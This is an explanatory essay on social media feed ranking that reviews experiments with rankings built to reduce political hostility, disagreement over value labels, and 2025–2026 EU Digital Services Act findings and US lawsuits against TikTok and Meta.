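Participants had slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Both added posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, and the researchers note that news is often unpleasant. Even Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of current events. Empathy for the other party and support for political violence also didn't change significantly.

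Well-being didn't change either, which is reassuring because hiding toxic posts in the other experiment worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic moved such posts down without hiding them, and its effect on well-being was 0.003 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.05 SD. The two studies used different questionnaires, so the comparison is only approximate.

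### Limits of a browser extension

The extension worked only in desktop Chrome, and the researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use there. Most social media use takes place on phones, so many participants presumably still saw the ordinary rankings for much of the day. The extension also left advertisements and uncaptioned videos in place.

More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, about 17,000 installed the extension, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but those who stayed may not resemble ordinary users. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

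Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed the feed for everybody, because people's friends would share less hostile material, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. This is plausible, but creators would also learn what kinds of posts the classifiers score highly. A writer who knew that the formula ranked personal stories higher could easily invent one and add it to any attack.

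### Moving hostile posts and extreme users down

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed the order of posts in users' feeds but not the pool of posts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, 1,256 American users of X took part in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. A browser extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others.

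People who saw fewer hostile posts became warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became colder, with similar effects on Democrats and Republicans. Stray and colleagues estimated the change at 2.1 points on the 100-point scale after ten days. This is good evidence that the position of hostile posts in a feed affects how people feel about their opponents, at least briefly, but a longer experiment would be needed to show whether the effect lasts. However, participants who saw fewer hostile posts also spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

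Researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago built whole feeds on Bluesky, a social network similar to X that lets outsiders do this. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the study, which appeared in *Nature*. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 American users received one of three feeds: engagement-ranked, chronological, or one called "diversified extremity". The diversified feed ranked posts from people who post extremely often lower, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

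Compared with date order, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. It also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how much other users disapproved of toxic posts. People with the diversified feed saw less toxicity and outrage than those with the engagement-ranked feed and judged others' disapproval more accurately. After the election, they also enjoyed Bluesky more.

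This experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward than the earlier comparisons on X, because the researchers knew exactly what each feed was designed to do. But their engagement ranking didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. It may have been much worse at attracting engagement than a large company's ranking, which would make it easier to beat. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the university's summary doesn't include how much time people spent on each feed.

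*The New York Times* reported in November 2020 that Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a model to predict which posts they would call bad. When Facebook ranked those posts lower in a test, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The company then tested and adopted a weaker demotion, which left more of the bad posts in view but did not reduce visits.

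Any loss of usage in these experiments is small or uncertain, and it varies between platforms. But the Facebook test shows that a company may refuse to accept such a loss even when its own users say the demoted posts are bad for the world.

### Whose judgement do the labels reflect?

Facebook's question let each respondent decide what "good for the world" meant. Researchers who define a value more carefully still find that people disagree about which posts express it. For *Whose Values?* (2025), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 1,079 Americans to label 5,211 posts from X using a list of 19 values from cross-cultural psychology. One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. Everyone who labelled it agreed that it expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

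Agreement between people was low, and agreement between people and an off-the-shelf language model was even lower. This is a problem for values engineering, which usually treats the majority's label, or a language model's, as correct. Epstein and colleagues instead trained a model that adjusts its labels to each person after seeing a few of that person's own answers. People agreed with its predictions more than they agreed with one another.

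Personal labels would help someone who wants to see more humility in their own feed, but they are less useful for protecting other people. If a user considers insults to immigrants respectful, those insults would count as respectful in that user's feed, and the people insulted would have no say. For such cases the platform needs a common standard, which somebody has to set.

### Editors and the public

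In a newspaper, setting the standard is part of the editor's job. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, developed a method called NAILS that lets editors choose what share of recommendations should go to each category of news. It multiplies each article's predicted chance of interesting the reader by a correction:

new score = old chance × (target share of the category ÷ current share of the category)

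Suppose crime stories make up 30% of the recommendations and opinion pieces 5%, while the editors want 20% and 10%. The method multiplies a reader's chance of choosing each crime story by two-thirds and doubles the chance for each opinion piece. For a reader with a 0.06 chance of choosing a crime story and a 0.03 chance of choosing an opinion piece, the scores become 0.04 and 0.06, so the opinion piece moves ahead. A reader with a much stronger taste for crime stories would still see the crime story first.

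The researchers tested NAILS on records from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, whose owner employs some of them. When the target was the mix of categories editors had made available, the ranking predicted readers' clicks slightly better than before. When the target gave every category an equal share, the predictions generally got worse. By the researchers' measure, NAILS closed only about a tenth of the gap between readers' top ten articles and the editors' mix, whereas an older method closed nearly nine-tenths. The test used past clicks, so how readers would respond is still unknown.

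Platforms have less claim than newspapers to editorial authority. A newspaper's readers know that editors choose its contents, and they can buy a different paper. Platforms serve people with many different political views, who often have no similar alternative, and their staff didn't take their jobs to edit for a whole country.

Public participation could make the choice more legitimate. Stray and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a volunteer food delivery service that had to choose which recipients got each donation. Drivers, donors, recipients and employees each helped build a computer model of their own priorities. The models then voted on each decision by ranking the options, with points awarded for each place. The project's researchers reported that the new system distributed food better and that people considered it fairer.

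A delivery service can list most of the people it affects and ask them about one kind of decision, while a global platform makes many kinds of decision and some of the people it harms have no account. The platform could consult a random sample of the public, but those people would still have to settle conflicts such as the one between free expression and safety, where a majority may vote against the people who most need protection.

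### Is ranking for social values manipulation?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge aimed to change how Americans feel about political parties. Its participants had agreed to take part in research, but many people would call it manipulation if a company did the same to all its users without telling them.

The usual reply is that every ranking involves some choice. Stray and colleagues (2022) argue that it may be impossible to build a recommender that avoids bad outcomes without also defining good ones. A rule against false news, for instance, doesn't determine which true stories a recommender should show. Engagement ranking also reflects someone's decision about what to reward, and X's ranking changed political opinions in 2023, whether or not anyone intended that. Date order isn't neutral either, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

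This is a good answer to anyone who wants a platform to stop influencing people altogether. But it could also be used to defend a ranking designed to help one party, not only one designed to reduce hostility, so the choice of goal needs a separate defence. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not to remove it or impose agreement. Their classifiers don't always separate constructive conflict from the destructive kind. One defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards. A furious but accurate post about a corrupt official fits that definition, so it would lose points.

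In these experiments, the software scored posts for qualities such as compassion or hostility, and the researchers used surveys of political attitudes only to measure the effects. If a company put the survey answers into the reward, the recommender would become another system with an incentive to change its users, because it would be rewarded for anything that made them like their political opponents, including flattering falsehoods about those opponents.

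A feed that people choose is much harder to call manipulative than one that a company imposes. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, members of its team are now building open-source recommenders for Bluesky and related apps, so that people can choose or create a feed ranked for social values. But few people use the controls they already have, and those who choose a calmer feed may not be the ones whose posts and votes worry others.

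## What can the law make platforms measure and change?

A company that makes its feed calmer may lose viewing time to a rival that doesn't. A law can put the same duty on every company and require measurements that companies wouldn't make voluntarily. A European Union law covers recommender systems directly. In the United States, most of the pressure on platforms has come from lawsuits.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

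The strictest parts of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these platforms. Several of their duties bear on effects that a reward leaves out:

- Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions.
- Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that their services create, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and mental health.
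- Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.
- Article 38 requires them to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict what somebody likes or will do.
- Article 40 requires them to give researchers data for studying systemic risks.

A platform can explain its parameters in general terms, for example by stating that it considers likes and viewing time without publishing their weights. The feed without profiling helps only users who choose it.

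The duty to assess risks is broader and can protect people who have no account. A campaign of incitement against a minority would count as a systemic risk, though a rumour about one shopkeeper probably wouldn't.

Outsiders can check a platform's assessment only if they have data. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*.

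### The findings on addictive design

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to assess how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender could harm users. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also thought the app's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

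On 10 July the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. This time it said Meta should make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The law firm Slaughter and May objected that the DSA neither defines nor prohibits addictive design, and that the Commission was therefore demanding a new product on a vague legal basis. The firm also suggested the Commission should have waited for the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law expected to deal with addictive design.

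The objection is stronger against the proposed remedy than against the duty to assess risks, where the DSA explicitly requires platforms to consider the design of their recommenders. If Meta's formula ranked posts only by engagement, halving the weight of every kind of engagement would not change their order. A regulator that wants a less engagement-oriented feed therefore has to specify what should count instead, or which outcome should improve.

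### The finding on TikTok's For You feed

The Commission was more specific on 6 November 2026, when it issued preliminary findings about the recommender behind TikTok's For You feed. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials believed no regulator had taken such an action against an engagement-based recommender before. The officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos, which can become harmful when shown repeatedly.

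The alleged loop starts when someone watches or likes a few videos about weight loss or sadness, and the recommender then shows them more. The Commission says repeated exposure can increase anxiety and body dissatisfaction and worsen existing eating disorders. It also says TikTok's safeguards do not break the loop, because attempts to vary the feed leave too many similar videos in it and refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

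TikTok users can press "not interested", but the recommender gives more weight to viewing time than to this request, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. The Commission therefore suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what users say they want.

In an invented formula, a video scores 0.01 for each second the user is likely to watch, plus the probability of a like. If the user has pressed "not interested" on a similar video, the score falls by 0.15.

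| Video | Predicted seconds | Chance of a like | Deduction | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad video | 40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Football video | 15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The sad video still ranks first after the user asks to see fewer like it, because the formula includes viewing time. If the formula leaves out viewing time, the request puts the football video first.

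But the change would not help a user who never presses the button and has a 0.30 chance of liking the sad video, which would still score twice as high as the football video. TikTok could also replace viewing time with a prediction of whether the user will finish the video, which would carry much of the same information. If likes and comments became the main signals, TikTok might repeat some of Facebook's experience after 2018. YouTube adopted watch time because ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading videos.

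It is therefore reasonable to test removing viewing time, but nobody outside TikTok can be confident that it would reduce harm. The Commission has also asked TikTok to make its controls easier to use and to test the algorithm regularly.

TikTok rejected the findings, telling Reuters that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements and that it gives users direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The Commission's investigators had worked for two and a half years, using TikTok's internal documents and analysing about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't adjust to them. TikTok can examine the evidence, but independent researchers can't yet judge how good it is.

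If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Neither TikTok nor its owner, ByteDance, publishes its turnover. For comparison, 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion.

The Commission had not announced a final decision on the For You feed by 11 November. Its preliminary finding on the feed was its fifth against TikTok, and the company had not yet faced far-reaching consequences, as the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complained in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026).

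In September the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. A platform could claim to comply by adding another signal, such as the predicted survey answers that Facebook already uses in ranking Reels, and giving it a tiny weight.

### What American courts have decided

American courts have ordered Meta to pay large sums in 2026, but the findings behind the payments concern different kinds of conduct.

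| Case | Subject of the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., Los Angeles, March | Negligent design by Meta and YouTube | $6 million in damages |
| New Mexico, March | Breaches of consumer protection law, including false statements about safety | $375 million penalty |
| New Mexico, August | Public nuisance | $567 million fund and changes for minors |
| State attorneys general, August | Addictive design, deception and children's data | Settlement of up to about $17 billion, with no finding |
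| New Mexico, October | False statements about privacy, misinformation and hate speech | $25 billion penalty |

K.G.M., a young woman, blamed the platforms' design for harm to her mental health. The jury awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google, which owns YouTube. The court refused in June to overturn the verdict, and Meta is appealing, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*. The verdict concerned one person's injuries, and it covered the design of whole products, so it doesn't establish how much of the harm came from ranking rather than from features such as infinite scroll.

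Thousands of similar cases are pending, but few have produced findings. Geo News' *Meta settles with teen during trial testing claims social media caused depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for test trials settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district settled with every company. By the end of October, Snap was the only company still expected to face the second Los Angeles trial.

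New Mexico's first case against Meta came closer to a finding about ranking. After the jury imposed the $375 million penalty, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a separate trial without a jury on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. In August he concluded that it had. According to SCC Online, he held that Meta had knowingly used engagement-optimising features that harmed adolescents. But he considered these features together with notifications, like counts and contact between children and predators, so his ruling doesn't isolate the effect of ranking either.

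His remedies did not require Meta to change its ranking. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) lists his orders for minors, including hidden like counts, no notifications overnight or during school, and a limit of 90 hours a month (about three hours a day). He also required Meta to file public compliance reports twice a year. Meta said it would appeal.

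Biedscheid refused to order changes to the algorithm for two reasons. PPC Land's *Meta faces 567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports that he described the state's proposals as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He also thought an order about ranking would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

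These reasons are hard to satisfy together. The state could have made its request measurable by asking for a limit on how many dieting videos a teenager sees in an evening. But an order about a particular subject interferes with speech more directly than a general order to design a safer algorithm.

The judge also let Meta keep autoplay and infinite scroll, partly because its competitors use them. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish 567 million fund*, the judge thought that banning them at one company could damage it unreasonably, so legislators or regulators should deal with them.

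The $25 billion penalty came from a different New Mexico lawsuit. In September, a jury found that Meta had committed 43 million violations by misleading Facebook users, mainly about how it protected their data and handled misinformation and hate speech. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports that Meta plans to appeal. The penalty is by far the largest, but it is not evidence that Facebook's ranking harmed anyone.

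### The settlement with the states

A settlement ended the trial that might have examined Meta's design most thoroughly. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial in Oakland on 18 August as test cases for a larger group of states. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

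Under Meta's settlement, teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and most of both apps will be closed to them from midnight to 6 a.m. They will be able to choose a chronological feed, and parents who use Meta's supervision tools can make it the default. Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* explains that the settlement does not require Meta to change its personalised ranking. Since few people use optional controls, most teenagers will probably keep the ranked feed unless their parents change the default.

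Part of the settlement addresses competition between platforms. Meta owes about $5 billion of the total only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. If they do, Meta must also lengthen the night-time block and tighten the daily limit. Meta would then give up more of teenagers' time, but its main rivals would give up some too.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents for ten years, and could find out whether the new limits help teenagers or just move them to other apps. But parents and scientists may never see the results, because the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, according to a researcher quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise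 not binding.

### Is a ranking a form of speech?

Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some critics of the settlement argued that a law or court order imposing the same terms would be unconstitutional. Whether they are right about ranking depends partly on whether a platform expresses anything through its feed.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts as protected expression, like a newspaper's editorial choices, when the platform applies its own content standards. It did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to user behaviour. A pure engagement ranking may therefore have less protection than a ranking designed to promote respectful discussion. This would be odd, because a platform could strengthen its legal position by adding social values to its formula. Most large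 feeds already combine the two approaches by predicting engagement and demoting some kinds of content.

In 2024 California and New York passed laws that require a parent's consent before platforms can show minors what the laws call addictive feeds, which select posts using data about the user. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged California's law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the rule on feeds, partly because whether a feed counts as speech can vary between platforms. It did block a rule that hid like counts from minors by default. In New Mexico, however, Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to hide like counts and declined to order changes to its feed.

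Google, Meta and TikTok have also sued California over a law on "addictive features" for under-16s, according to *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* (Holt, 2026). So it is still unclear how far an American state can regulate ranking, even for children.

The same concern applies in Europe, although the Commission stresses that its TikTok case is not about removing content. A rule against repeated videos about depression could hide videos that help people recover. It would also let officials decide which legal subjects people may see often. A rule requiring platforms to make the "not interested" button effective, or to remove viewing time from the formula, would avoid that problem because it would apply equally to every subject.

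### How much evidence should the law require?

Scientific evidence that ranking harms mental health is still limited, and platforms can reasonably object to paying for harms that nobody has shown they caused. This objection is stronger in a negligence case, where the plaintiff has to show that the product contributed to her own injury, than under the DSA, which requires a platform to look for serious risks before anybody has proved harm. The DSA's requirement seems fair when the platform holds most of the data needed to prove harm.

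Requiring a particular redesign takes better evidence, because changes that seem sensible can have unexpected effects. Showing posts in chronological order increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook, and hiding toxic posts appeared to worsen people's symptoms of anxiety and depression.

Liability can also discourage companies from collecting evidence. The states accused Meta of playing down internal research that linked Instagram to depression and anxiety among young people. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to do such research. A legal duty to measure these effects would remove the advantage of not knowing about them, at least if it applied to every company.

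*Better Feeds* (2025), a proposal from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends requiring platforms to run long-term holdouts continuously, publish the results and have independent auditors check them.

Large platforms have enough users to detect effects that most academic studies would miss. Standard calculations give the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

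| Difference between the groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Well-being differs by 0.06 SD | about 4,400 |
| Well-being differs by 0.02 SD | about 39,000 |
| Serious symptoms affect 1.1% instead of 1% | about 163,000 |

The last difference would mean 50,000 more people with serious symptoms among 50 million users. A platform with 100 million users could detect it with holdouts of well under 1% of them, provided those people answered the survey.

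A holdout measures only the difference between two rankings. If both maximise engagement, they may do the same harm, which the comparison would not detect, so some users would need a ranking that optimises a different reward. Holding out individuals also doesn't measure effects on other people, so regulators could require some tests that change the ranking for whole towns or schools.

Holdouts also raise an ethical problem. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in February 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide on TikTok. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin, he was in a control group from which the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. We can't know whether those changes would have saved him.

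Companies need some comparison to learn whether a safeguard works. But TikTok's control group contained about 10% of its users. On a platform with 100 million users, that would be 10 million people, about 60 times the largest number in the table. A law that requires holdouts could limit their size and require the company to stop as soon as one group is clearly doing worse. It could also forbid companies to withhold safeguards from minors, although they would then learn less about whether those safeguards work for minors.

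### Risk reports as another proxy

A company that has to satisfy a regulator may optimise its risk report instead of reducing the risk. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds signs of this in TikTok's 2025 assessment. In it, TikTok acknowledges that repeated exposure to similar videos can harm people even if each video follows its rules. TikTok tries to break up such sequences but doesn't state how much repetition it tolerates.

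TikTok rates a broad category of risks together, including long sessions, repeated videos, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates this category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cites removals of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the sequences consist largely of videos that don't break the rules, so removing more rule-breaking videos may not shorten them. TikTok also reports how many people adopt its tools, but not whether the tools change what those people see.

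Isola argues that safeguards should be judged by whether they reduce how often, and for how long, people receive harmful sequences. TikTok could measure this by comparing users who have a safeguard with a small holdout group without it.

Companies could manipulate even this measure if the regulator turned it into a simple target. If a rule allowed at most five similar videos in a row, a recommender could insert a cat video after every fifth video about dieting. The feed would comply, although five-sixths of it would still be about dieting. Counting the share of similar videos over a week would catch this, but the company might then define "similar" more narrowly.

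The Commission's secret tests make such tricks harder, but they also make it harder for an honest company to know what it must achieve. Schools handle the same problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam questions secret. The Commission could likewise publish the outcomes it intends to measure, such as the share of a vulnerable user's feed that concerns one subject, without revealing the accounts and videos it will use.
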